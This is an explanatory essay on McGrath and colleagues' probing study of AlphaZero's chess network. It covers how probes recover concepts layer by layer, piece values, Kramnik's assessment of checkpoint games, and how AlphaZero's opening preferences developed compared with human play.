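Whether a player can capture the opponent's queen depends on which pieces stand on the same line and whether the squares between them are empty. A convolution combines each square only with its immediate neighbours, so the network has to compute such facts layer by layer.

A white rook on a1 can capture a black queen on a8 if the squares between them are empty. A network could detect this capture by passing a marker up the file. The first convolution can mark a2, because a rook stands next to it. The second can mark a3, because a2 is empty and already marked. The seventh reaches the queen on a8. A pawn on a4 would stop the marker. Each layer has two convolutions, so the network could detect captures from one or two squares away in layer 1, three or four squares away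 in layer 2, and seven squares away in layer 4. The same method would work along a bishop's diagonals.

In the earliest layers, probes for whether the queen can be captured should succeed only when the capturing piece is close to her. Their accuracy should rise in later layers as longer captures become detectable. McGrath and colleagues saw such a gradual rise for many concepts related to threats. They conclude that the early layers compute which moves are possible, and their direct inspection of the activations supports this.

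But distance can explain only part of the rise. No square is more than seven steps from any other, so by the fourth layer information from every square can reach every other square. Where accuracy keeps increasing after that, the network must still be combining facts it has already brought together, as some chess rules require. For instance, a piece that shields its own king may be unable to make a capture that would otherwise be possible.

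A check involves the same kind of line as a queen capture, with the king as the target. The journal version of the study also charts a slightly harder concept, whether the player to move has a pawn pinned to the king. In this pin, an enemy piece, the pawn and the king stand on one line with nothing else between them. A marker passed along that line would miss the pin if it stopped at the first piece, so the network would have to pass it through exactly one pawn.

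A mate threat exists when the opponent has a move that would give checkmate at once. The move must attack the king, the king must have no safe square, and the player must be unable to capture the attacking piece or block its line. Probes predict this concept with high accuracy, and the accuracy keeps rising through the whole network, well past the point where most other concepts level off. This late rise fits a concept that the network can compute only after simpler ones, such as possible moves and attacked squares.

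### What the penalty hides

A probe can easily predict how many pieces one side has, from the raw input or from any layer, at every stage of training. The difference in material between the two sides becomes predictable only after training, and accuracy increases with depth. This is true even of the simple version, which is one side's total minus the other's and could be calculated exactly as a weighted sum of the raw input. The probes don't find this sum because the L1 penalty keeps most of their weights at zero.

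A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. In a probe that starts with all weights at zero, a weight moves only if twice the covariance between its activation and the concept is greater than λ. The smallest λ in the study was 0.003. Suppose a player has a knight on f5 in 1 percent of positions and, in those positions, is 0.1 points further ahead in material than average. Twice the covariance is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is below 0.003, so the weight stays at zero.

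The player's own material total varies much more than the difference between the sides, because both sides lose pieces as a game goes on. If that total is 5 points above average when there is a knight on f5, twice the covariance is 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.1, and the probe gives that knight a nonzero weight. A sparse probe can therefore estimate one side's material from the raw input but miss the difference between the sides.

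McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network encodes the material difference compactly in its later layers, so a probe needs few weights to find it. This is a real change in the network, but it differs from learning to detect a capture, which no weighted sum of the input can do. The compact encoding probably affects the results for the total score too. Material often makes up a large part of that score, so probes on the raw input may do badly partly because the penalty on their weights keeps them from recovering the material difference. Some of the later improvement would then come from the network gathering material into a few activations rather than from subtler judgements.

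The penalty can also make the probe miss information that a layer stores square by square. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one of a layer's 256 grids has a positive number on the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it, and zeros everywhere else. The layer would then show perfectly whether the queen can be captured, but the probe would need a weight for every square where the queen might stand. Opponents lose queens on some squares much more often than on others, so a strict penalty might leave weights only on the most common squares, and the probe would miss captures on the rest.

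This may be why probes predict Stockfish's threats score only moderately well. The score combines many kinds of threat all over the board, each weighted by how much Stockfish's programmers decided it was worth. A low r² could therefore mean that the network does not compute the threats, that it spreads them over too many activations, or that it weights them differently from Stockfish. The first explanation is unlikely, at least for queen captures and mate threats, because probes predict both with high accuracy. McGrath and colleagues think that scattered encoding is at least partly responsible, but their data do not separate it from a difference in weighting.

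Pawn concepts make up a disproportionate share of the concepts that probes predict badly, and a few of these stay near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues point out that a position usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need more weights for a pawn concept and incur a higher penalty. The concept in the last row of the table is also difficult because whether a pawn counts depends on the colour of the bishop's square, and the bishop may be anywhere on the board.

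Alternatively, AlphaZero's network may not compute some of these features. The human list contains them because players find them useful to name, but a network trained to predict results and moves may not need to keep count of, say, isolated pawns. The low scores fit both explanations, and about a third of the custom concepts concern pawns, so a considerable part of the list remains undecided. The study's positive findings are firmer for piece activity, king safety and direct threats than for pawn structure.

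Some concepts score highly at every layer and every training step. Some of these, like one side's piece count, are obvious from the input, and others may take very few values in practice.

### Concepts that fade in the later layers

Threats and imbalance also depart from the common pattern. In well-trained networks, probes predict them best from an early layer, and accuracy drops dramatically in later layers. For imbalance, this drop appears after about 100,000 training steps, and McGrath and colleagues could no longer recover the concept at the last layer. For threats, they also describe how the probes' predictions match Stockfish's score more closely as training begins, then less closely as it continues.

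It is less certain whether Stockfish's material score also becomes less predictable from later layers, because the two versions of the study differ. The 2021 text lists material among the concepts that drop in later layers, but elsewhere it describes the material difference as becoming more predictable with depth. In the journal version, two chart captions name the material score, and one adds that the score becomes less predictable from later layers after 100,000 steps. The 2021 caption with this remark names imbalance instead. The journal text also cites the same figure for the disappearance of imbalance, although none of the figure's captions mention it.

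The word "imbalance" most likely dropped out of the journal caption. If so, both versions support the fall in imbalance well, while the fall in material rests mainly on the list in the 2021 text. Writers describing the study can easily confuse the two. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com article, Doggers introduces the finding as one about imbalance, then writes that AlphaZero matches Stockfish's "evaluation of material" more and more closely before diverging from it.

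The decline must occur because later blocks change the activations that the probe relies on, since information does not fade in this network merely by passing through more layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results, which later layers draw on for further calculations and then either discard or keep in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. The finding that imbalance plays almost no direct part in the network's evaluation supports this view for that concept.

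A second explanation is that AlphaZero evaluates imbalance differently from Stockfish. Sadler and Regan had already suspected this from the games, and McGrath and colleagues see the drop as evidence of it inside the network. Probes could still succeed in the early layers if those layers hold the inputs to Stockfish's formula, such as which side has two bishops, because a probe could combine them as the formula does. Later layers might contain only AlphaZero's own assessment of those inputs, from which Stockfish's number would be hard to recover.

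The decline may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probes are sparse. If the later layers spread a concept over more activations, the score falls even though the information is still present and linearly encoded. Fitting the same probes with a weaker sparsity penalty would help identify this case. Without that test, the decline shows only that sparse linear probes recover the concept less well in later layers.

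Even so, this matters for research on neural networks, because many studies look only at the last layer, often with t-SNE, which plots activations as points on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. A study of only AlphaZero's last layer would have found little trace of imbalance and might have concluded that the network never computes anything like it.

### The largest errors

Almost no probe was perfect, so McGrath and colleagues checked whether the mistakes had a pattern. When a probe makes mistakes on a simple, objective concept, such as a contested open file, the information is probably missing or the penalty prevents the probe from finding it. Mistakes on a concept that involves judgement might also result from a systematic difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero.

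The group tested this with the total score. They calculated the squared error of the probe's prediction for every test position, using layer 10 of the fully trained network, where accuracy was high. They then looked at the positions with errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

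According to the journal version, these captures belong to exchanges that are still in progress. For example, after 1. e4 e5 2. d4 exd4 3. Qxd4 Qf6 4. Nf3 Qxd4, Black has just taken White's queen, and White can take back with 5. Nxd4. Before this reply, White has 29 points of material and Black has 38. Afterwards, both have 29. Stockfish's formula evaluates the position as it stands, so it counts White as a queen down. A probe that correctly predicted a roughly level game would therefore miss Stockfish's score by around nine pawns.

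McGrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two programs search. Stockfish's formula can leave out captures that are one move away because its search normally deals with them, as a forum post about the study, *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, also points out. A simulation in AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so the network must take the coming capture into account to give the search a useful evaluation of the position.

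An L1 penalty could also explain these errors. It pulls a probe's predictions towards the average, so the probe will tend to underestimate the size of all extreme scores. A player who is temporarily a queen down has one of the most extreme scores in human games, so these positions might produce the largest errors even if the network contained no information about the recapture.

A t-SNE map of the layer's activations also counts against this. The outliers lay surprisingly close together, but other positions with extremely high or low Stockfish scores also formed clusters, many of which contained no outliers. An extreme score alone was therefore not enough to cause a large error. The activations seem to differ between unfinished exchanges and positions in which one side has lost its material for good, as one would expect if the network represents the available capture.

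The authors add that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried and that they did not adjust the cutoff, so they did not pick a striking case from many. They also expect this case to be exceptional, and think that many other errors are failures of the probe. A dozen positions can show that the network sometimes takes a pending capture into account, but not how reliably.

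### Evidence of looking one move ahead

The network analyses a position in a single pass, without playing out any moves. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless argue that it performs a limited form of look-ahead, and their evidence is the unfinished queen exchanges and the mate threat concept. Recognising a mate threat requires considering a move the opponent has not yet made and checking that the player would have no answer to it.

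Training encourages the network to learn this because its prior has to match the outcome of the search, and it will do so more accurately if the network can predict some consequences of a move by itself. In the 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that training has built at least one move of look-ahead into the network. In the journal version, they write more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

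The caution seems justified, because a probe could predict many mate threats without any look-ahead. Half of the positions in the balanced test set contain no mate threat, and in many of those the king is presumably quite safe. A probe could therefore classify many positions correctly even if the network only recognised exposed kings with enemy pieces nearby. However, accuracy for mate threats keeps rising in the later layers, where most concepts have levelled off. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, since it suggests that the network does further computation on the threats themselves. A stricter test would include positions in which the king is just as exposed but has one escape square, because recognising general danger would not help a probe distinguish these from mate threats.

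The queen exchanges are less open to this objection because they appeared as errors by a probe trained to predict a different concept, not to detect captures. But recognizing an available capture requires less than recognizing a forced mate. Together, the two findings make a reasonable case that the network's activations reflect the immediate consequences of some moves, though they provide no evidence of longer calculation.

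### The second training run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis for the full set of concepts on a second run of AlphaZero with a different seed, so the network started from different random parameters and trained on different self-play games. An individual activation need not have the same role in both networks, so they fitted new probes. The charts from the two runs can still be compared because they show only how well each concept can be predicted at a given layer and step. They report "remarkable consistency" between the runs in how the concepts developed.

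The two training runs shared a common pattern, which is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one random starting point. But both runs used the same network design and training settings, and the researchers tested both on human games with the same kind of probe. Features such as the plateau after layer 10 could therefore be specific to this design, which can only be checked by testing other chess networks. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of the study, told Doggers that the agreement between training runs was "by no means absolute". He said the course of training sometimes looked a little different, and the networks ended up preferring different openings.

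## The order in which concepts come to shape AlphaZero's evaluation

A probe that accurately predicts king safety from AlphaZero's activations doesn't show whether an exposed king makes the network expect a worse result. To study this link, McGrath and colleagues used a regression to predict the output of the value head, the network's forecast of the result, from the values of human concepts. They fitted the regression separately for each checkpoint, so changes in the regression's weights show how the network's evaluation developed during training.

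### Predicting the network's forecast

The model has the form

v̂(z⁰) = tanh(w₁c₁(z⁰) + w₂c₂(z⁰) + … + b),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the values of the chosen concepts in position z⁰, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the value head itself ends with the same function.

If material, in points, were the only concept, with a weight of 0.2 and a constant of 0, a lead of one point would give a forecast of 0.20, five points 0.76, and ten points 0.96. The second five points add much less than the first five, which suits chess because a player who is already winning gains little from further captures.

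A program finds the weights by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and the network's actual output v over 100,000 positions. The probes for many-valued concepts used squared error, but McGrath and colleagues explain in the 2021 version that squared error underestimated the pieces' weights here.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose one player is exactly a rook ahead in ten positions. The network's forecast is 0.9 in nine of them and −0.2 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to win back the rook and more. A model that knows only the piece counts must give all ten the same forecast. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.79, and absolute error at the median, 0.9. With a constant of 0, the rook's weight would be 1.07 under squared error and 1.47 under absolute error, so the one unusual position would reduce the weight by more than a quarter under squared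 error. Such positions do occur in human games, such as the unfinished queen exchanges among the probe's largest errors.

The weights measure association. A large weight means the forecast tends to rise with the concept, which could happen even if the network never calculated the concept and relied instead on something that usually accompanies it.

### The value of the pieces

McGrath and colleagues began with the simplest version of the model. Its five concepts are the differences between the two players in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They left out positions in which both sides had the same pieces, because all five differences are then zero and provide no information about what a piece is worth. They then divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. For example, if a pawn had a weight of 0.25 and a rook 1.25, the rook would be worth five pawns.

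After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted values were close to those in chess manuals. The group fitted the model to three training runs with different seeds, using three samples for each, so the finding does not depend on one run.

Dividing by the pawn's weight makes the values easy to compare with human ones, but it hides how much material matters overall. A network that hardly responded to material could have the same ratios as one that responded to little else. The ratios are also unreliable early in training, when the pawn's weight is close to zero and a small change in it causes a large change in every other piece's value.

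AlphaZero's games had already yielded similar piece values. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, studied how rule changes would affect chess. For each set of rules, they trained AlphaZero from scratch and had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. Their model also applied tanh to a weighted sum of piece differences, but they fitted it to the final results of the games instead of the value head, using squared error. The table shows their estimates for ordinary chess and two variants, along with two conventional systems they cite for comparison, all in pawns.

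| System or rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human system | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman's system (1999) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

For ordinary chess, only the rook's value falls slightly outside the range of existing systems, which Tomašev and colleagues give as 4.5 to 5.5 for the rook. They caution against treating their figures as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and the sample does not cover the full variety of human play.

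The two studies are only partly independent checks on each other, because if the value head predicts the results of self-play games well, models of its forecasts and of the results should give roughly the same piece values. The variants are more informative. When pawns can move in more ways, they become stronger, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. A queen drops from 9.5 pawns to fewer than 6 when pawns can move sideways. A fitting procedure that produced conventional values regardless of the data would not have shown this drop. The familiar piece values therefore seem to follow from the rules of ordinary chess, which would explain why humans and AlphaZero both arrived at them.

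### Six concepts in one model

McGrath and colleagues compared material with other considerations by fitting the model again with six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. For each concept, they used the phased difference between the sides. They divided each difference by its standard deviation because Stockfish's scores for these concepts vary over very different ranges. Each weight then shows how strongly the forecast responds to a difference of typical size in that concept.

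| Concept | Weight during training, according to the journal version |
|---|---|
| Material | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps; most of its growth comes between 10,000 and 30,000 steps |
| Space | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps; substantial growth from 32,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Very small weight at 32,000 steps, then quickly back to about zero |

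In this table, a weight "differs from zero" if the difference is statistically significant at the 95 percent level. None of the six weights in the untrained network passed this test. The error bars again combine three samples from each of three training runs, so they are based on only three independent runs.

Material dominates early in training. Doggers notes from the charts that its weight then reaches a plateau and later decreases, while mobility and king safety become more important. ChessBase, summarizing the work of McGrath and colleagues, called this development surprisingly human-like, because people also begin by counting pieces and only later learn to judge the rest of a position.

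A plausible reason that material comes first is that the side with more pieces left will usually win as long as both sides in the self-play games give pieces away by accident. An exposed king also matters little if the opponent cannot carry out an attack. Once both sides can hold on to their pieces, attacks and piece activity decide more games, so the results used to train the value head contain more information about them.

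The 2021 version gives a somewhat different chronology, dating material to 16,000 steps and describing space as a late concept. The dates for material are compatible, because a weight can be distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps and still do most of its growing much later. The disagreement about space is harder to resolve. Its early weight may have been real but too small to stand out in the first analysis, or it may depend on how the group fitted the model. Both versions place material before king safety and mobility, so that part of the order is better supported than the position of space.

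### How overlapping concepts affect the weights

Some of the six concepts overlap. A player with an extra rook usually attacks more squares, so material and mobility tend to rise together. Squares that are safe for knights and bishops can count towards both space and mobility. Because the model divides the credit for a prediction among overlapping concepts, each concept's weight depends on which other concepts are in the model.

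The effect is easiest to see in an ordinary linear regression with two concepts, in which all quantities are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The weight of the first concept is

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two concepts with the forecast and ρ is their correlation with each other. Suppose material has a correlation of 0.7 with the forecast, mobility has one of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Material then receives a weight of (0.7 − 0.30)/0.64 = 0.63, and mobility receives (0.5 − 0.42)/0.64 = 0.13. On its own, mobility would predict the forecast fairly well, but material already accounts for most of what it predicts.

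Suppose that by a later checkpoint, mobility's correlation with the forecast has risen to 0.6 and the other correlations are unchanged. Mobility's weight more than doubles, to 0.28. Material's weight falls to 0.53, although its correlation with the forecast is the same as before.

With six concepts, a tanh and absolute error, the formula no longer holds exactly, but the same mechanism applies. The late decline in material's weight is therefore weak evidence that an extra piece affects the trained network's evaluation less than it did earlier in training. Part of the decline may reflect the growing role of concepts that overlap with material. Fitting a separate model for each concept would help distinguish these explanations.

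Overlap with material could also have lowered the weight of imbalance, since Stockfish calculates both from the pieces on the board. But the probes could also no longer recover imbalance from the last layer, on which the value head depends, which is further evidence that imbalance mattered less to the evaluation.

This problem affects the timing of the changes less. Stockfish's concepts do not depend on AlphaZero's network, so the correlations between them on a fixed set of positions are the same at every checkpoint. If the weights change sharply at 32,000 steps, the network's forecasts must have changed, even if the model cannot exactly separate the contribution of mobility from that of king safety.

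### Kramnik's account of the games

Kramnik gave a separate account based on AlphaZero's play. McGrath and colleagues took four checkpoints from a single training run and had each neighbouring pair play 100 games. Kramnik assessed the games before seeing the study's other results, so the regression could not have influenced his judgement.

| Pairing (later version first) | Wins | Draws | Losses | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
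|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 against 16,000 steps | 100 | 0 | 0 | Grasp of material |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | 79 | 20 | 1 | King safety in imbalanced positions |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | 52 | 20 | 8 | Judging which attacks will succeed |

The published results in the last row add up to 80 games, not 100. Counting a draw as half a win, the later version scored between 62 and 82 percent, depending on how the missing 20 games ended. It was clearly the stronger player in any case.

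Kramnik found that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material. It misjudged complex positions, entered unfavourable exchanges and lost because it ended up with fewer pieces. The 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of material, but it underestimated the 64,000-step version's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. Kramnik considered the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect. The 128,000-step version was much better at judging which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended accurately and won with the extra material. He saw less difference between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions in positional play and endgames.

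Kramnik's assessment agrees well with the regression. Material gains most of its weight between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and Kramnik saw the decisive improvement in AlphaZero's handling of material between 16,000 and 32,000. The weight of king safety grows substantially from 32,000 steps onward, and he named king safety as the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

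His description of a solid grasp of material at 32,000 steps can be consistent with piece values that approach the conventional ones only after 128,000. A player who thinks a rook is worth four pawns, or six, will still avoid losing one for nothing. The precise ratios matter mainly when players trade one kind of piece for another.

Kramnik's comments support only the order of material and king safety, because they do not single out mobility or space. Chess players commonly describe beginners' mistakes as lost pieces and stronger players' mistakes as misjudged attacks, and this habit may have shaped what he noticed. He also judged whole games, so if AlphaZero chose its moves by search, as it normally does, some of the improvement he saw may have come from better look-ahead, not the value head alone. Even so, the regression and the games are very different kinds of evidence, and it would be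 a considerable coincidence if both wrongly showed material before king safety at similar training steps.

### Whether tactical skill came before positional skill

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short forcing sequences of captures, checks and threats, while positional play concerns lasting features such as pawn structure and the placement of pieces. McGrath and colleagues tested this by playing further matches between checkpoints, starting from two sets of openings. Doggers names the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined, which tend to lead to quieter games, as examples from the positional set. The tactical set included the Najdorf Variation and the King's Indian Defence, which tend to be sharper.

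The group expressed the results as Elo gaps. If a player's average score per game is s, the estimated gap in rating is

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

In the match between the versions at 64,000 and 32,000 training steps, the later version had 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. It scored 79 + 10 = 89 points out of 100, so s is 0.89. Dividing 0.89 by 0.11 gives 8.09, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.908, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of 363 Elo points. The 100–0 result in the first pairing has no finite gap because the formula would divide by zero.

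In the matches with selected openings, the gaps between the earlier pair of versions were 365 points with one set and 343 with the other. Between the later pair, they were 152 and 123. Converted back into scores, the first two figures are 89.1 and 87.8 percent, and the other two are 70.6 and 67.0 percent. The later version therefore won by similar margins whichever set of openings the group used. (The lower scores also suggest a solution to the puzzle of the missing games. If all 20 were draws, the version at 128,000 steps scored 72 percent against the one at 64,000, close to these results, so the published "20 draws" may be a slip for 40.)

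McGrath and colleagues call the results circumstantial evidence and say that establishing the order of skills would take further work. The evidence may be even weaker than that description suggests. In a single 100-game match with a score of 89 percent and 20 draws, the standard error of the Elo gap is about 40 points, nearly twice the 22-point difference between the two sets. At that rate of draws, each set would need more than 2,000 games for a 22-point difference to be twice its standard error. Recalculating the 343-point gap from the rounded percentages in the paper gives 341, so a small part of the difference may also depend on rounding.

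The test's main weakness is that a larger Elo gap has no clear interpretation, and more games would not fix this. If the later version gained more in tactical openings, the network may have been learning tactics at that stage, or it may have lagged behind in tactics and been catching up. A larger gain in positional openings could equally mean that the network learned positional skills early or that it learned them late, after most of its tactics. The opening sets also do not separate the skills cleanly, since games from quiet openings contain tactics and a side can lose a sharp game because of a weak pawn structure. If quiet openings lead to more draws, that alone could pull the score towards 50 percent and shrink the Elo gap.

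A more direct test would compare how often each checkpoint finds the right move in two sets of positions, one where a short forcing sequence wins and one where the best move is a quiet improvement. The weights in the six-concept model do not clearly support Kramnik's remark either. Threats, the most tactical of the six concepts, become significant in the same period as mobility and, in the journal version, later than space.

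## AlphaZero's opening preferences compared with five centuries of human play

The opening is the only part of a chess game in which thousands of players face exactly the same positions, so AlphaZero's choices there can be compared directly with human ones. Silver and colleagues made a first comparison in 2017, charting how often each of the twelve most popular human openings appeared in AlphaZero's self-play games as training progressed. Each opening had more than 100,000 games in an online database. They report that AlphaZero discovered all twelve independently and played them frequently.

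AlphaZero also played a 100-game match against Stockfish from each opening. ChessBase (2018) counts 1,300 games in all, including the match without a prescribed opening. AlphaZero won every match convincingly. In the main line of the Ruy Lopez, it won 27 of its 50 games with White. Nielsen (2019), in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, calls this an amazing result because nobody had come close to causing Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, trouble in that line. Nielsen led Carlsen's team of analysts.

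The chart shows that AlphaZero's openings overlap with human ones, but not how far they differ. The listed openings were chosen for their popularity with humans, so an opening that AlphaZero played constantly and humans rarely play would be missing. In self-play, AlphaZero also chose the early moves of each game partly at random, so a line that its search rated as only acceptable would still appear in many games.

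### Counting first moves

McGrath and colleagues compared the whole distribution of moves and went back much further in time. They took the human games from ChessBase's Mega Database, whose oldest game was played in Valencia in 1475. They used all 135 games from 1400 to 1800, 1,175 games from 1800 to 1850 and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. From 1900 onwards they used about 10,000 games per decade. Before 1970 they drew these at random from games of at least 20 moves, and after 1970 they took the games of the highest-rated players. For AlphaZero they used the prior, the network's move probabilities before any search.

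White has twenty possible first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights. To measure how widely the choices spread, the group calculated the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₀ log₂ p₂₀),

where p₁ to p₂₀ are the shares of the twenty moves and the unit is the bit. If every game begins with the same move, H is 0. If two moves share the games equally, H is 1. Twenty equally common moves give the maximum, log₂ 20 = 4.32. Raising 2 to the power H converts the result into a number of equally common moves that would have the same entropy.

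| Source of first moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after 1,000,000 steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Average of the three runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Humans, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Humans, top level, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Early human players nearly always opened with 1. e4. Their first moves had an entropy of 0.33 bits, the same as a 94 to 6 percent split between two moves. In the early twentieth century 1. d4 became slightly more popular, and 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 became more common later. AlphaZero began training with all twenty first moves about equally likely, including the bad ones. It came to favor fewer of them, but still ended with about twice the variety of modern grandmasters.

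McGrath and colleagues do not settle why the two histories develop in opposite directions. They suggest that people and neural networks may differ fundamentally. They also point out that the human records mostly reflect the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record follows a single developing strategy and includes its games as a beginner.

The second explanation accounts for much of the contrast. An untrained network has the highest possible entropy, so its entropy can only fall. Entropy in the early human games was already near the minimum and had little room to do anything but rise, partly because nobody recorded games in which medieval beginners moved pawns at random. A fairer comparison would start AlphaZero's curve at a checkpoint that already plays sensible chess, and by then the network has discarded many of the weak first moves.

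The early human figure also rests on about one game for every two and a half years. With 135 games and a true share of 94 percent for 1. e4, the standard error is only about 2 percentage points, so chance is a minor problem. Selection is a more serious one, because the surviving games come from the players and authors who wrote them down, and those people may all have shared the same taste.

AlphaZero's first moves are more varied than human players' at the end of training, but exploration noise in self-play could account for the entire difference. The noise keeps some probability on every first move, as the group notes in the 2021 version. Suppose a player chose among four first moves with the variety of modern grandmasters, 1.87 bits of entropy, and noise then shifted 15 percent of the probability evenly onto the other sixteen. The entropy would rise to 2.80 bits, or to 3.02 if noise shifted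 20 percent. The three training runs fall in about the same range, between 2.76 and 3.02 bits.

Late in training, AlphaZero's prior swings towards 1. d4. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating this as strong evidence that 1. d4 is the better first move, because self-play consists of quick games with added randomness.

### The change between 25,000 and 60,000 steps

For the first 25,000 training steps, the prior over first moves stayed roughly uniform. Then the probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 rose together, and within about 30,000 more steps AlphaZero had adopted both. Most of the change for 1. e4 took 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the run.

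The network's preferences for later moves developed in the same period. After 1. e4 e5, it first gave more weight to both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly as it had adopted it and settled on 2. Nf3. Human players also regard 2. Nf3 as the standard move. One drawback of 2. d4 is that after 2...exd4 3. Qxd4 Nc6, White has to move the attacked queen again.

Black's replies to 1. e4 show the change most clearly. McGrath and colleagues grouped together the four classical answers, 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6. The untrained network gave these moves 20 percent of the probability, as expected for four of twenty possible moves. By 60,000 training steps they had 80 percent, an average of 20 percent each, while the other sixteen moves averaged 1.25 percent.

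The shift overlaps with the rise in probe accuracy at about 32,000 steps and comes just after material has gained most of its weight in the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues propose that the network now has the concepts it needs to recognise good openings. They were more specific in the 2021 version, suggesting that the network has learned enough about the value of the pieces to gain a tangible advantage from a sound first move such as 1. e4, rather than 1. f3.

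AlphaZero plausibly develops opening preferences after it learns the value of material, for the same reason that king safety gains weight only after material. A little more space or faster development affects the result only once both sides have stopped losing pieces by accident. Until then, search has no basis for favoring 1. e4 over 1. f3, so training the prior on its results produces no preference between them.

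This account does not require the network to use mobility or king safety, as the probes define them, when it chooses an opening. A general improvement in the value head would both raise the probes' accuracy and sharpen the prior, so two curves that bend at the same checkpoint are consistent with either this possibility or the group's proposal. One test would be to disturb the activations that carry information about mobility and see whether the opening preferences change, but the group did not try this.

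McGrath and colleagues discuss how far the timing depends on their training settings. Learning from random games does not alone explain why the first 25,000 steps were slow. The storage begins with 1 million positions from games by the untrained network, but training draws that many positions in fewer than 250 steps. By step 25,000, the program had replaced the network that generates the games 25 times, so the random games had run out long before the openings changed.

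The group expects the change to come earlier or later if the program replaces the network more or less often, because each new network produces better games for the next one to learn from. They also studied only the settings that had produced the strongest player in an earlier search over configurations. The figure of 25,000 steps therefore applies to this training set-up and is not a general measure of how much experience chess requires. The order, piece values before opening knowledge, is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it has a reason that does not depend on the settings.

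The group compares the sudden change to one that other researchers have found in large language models, whose ability to continue patterns also improves abruptly during long, otherwise gradual training. After the sudden change, AlphaZero's network continued to refine its openings through new self-play games for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Four runs and the Ruy Lopez

These changes all involve moves that almost every strong player would choose. To see what happens when two moves are about equally good, McGrath and colleagues looked at the Ruy Lopez, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks White's pawn on e4. The table gives the prior after 1,000,000 steps for four training runs with different seeds. The last column gives the total for all other moves.

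| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

AlphaZero settled on the Berlin Defence in two training runs and on 3...a6 in two others, each time giving the move at least 85 percent of the probability. In the run that McGrath and colleagues chart in detail, the preference for the Berlin formed quickly, after around 100,000 steps. Human players, by contrast, considered the Berlin slightly worse than 3...a6 for many years, until Kramnik took it up at the highest level and others worked out how to play it. Today many regard the two moves as equally good. McGrath and colleagues see the split between the runs as support for that judgement, since all four runs should have settled on the same move if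 it were clearly stronger.

In 2019 Nielsen noticed that AlphaZero, despite its aggressive style, favoured the solid Berlin with Black. He could see hardly any explanation except that the Berlin was a good or even optimal choice. The split also corrects this reading, because with a different seed the same training might have made AlphaZero favour 3...a6, and he might have concluded the same about that move.

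The search's exploration bonus may partly explain why each run commits so heavily to one of two equal moves. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + n) for a move with prior P and n visits. If two moves have the same average evaluation, the search keeps this ratio about the same for both, and so visits them in proportion to their priors. With priors of 60 and 40 percent, 800 simulations would divide into about 480 and 320. Training then pulls the priors towards these proportions, which leaves them about where they were.

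Only the exploration noise in this loop pushes the two moves back toward 50 percent each, so small random changes can add up over hundreds of replacements of the network. If the value head happens to rate one move slightly higher, that move gains visits in every round and can end up with almost all of them. A move can therefore have a prior of 90 percent even if it is only slightly stronger than the other, or no stronger.

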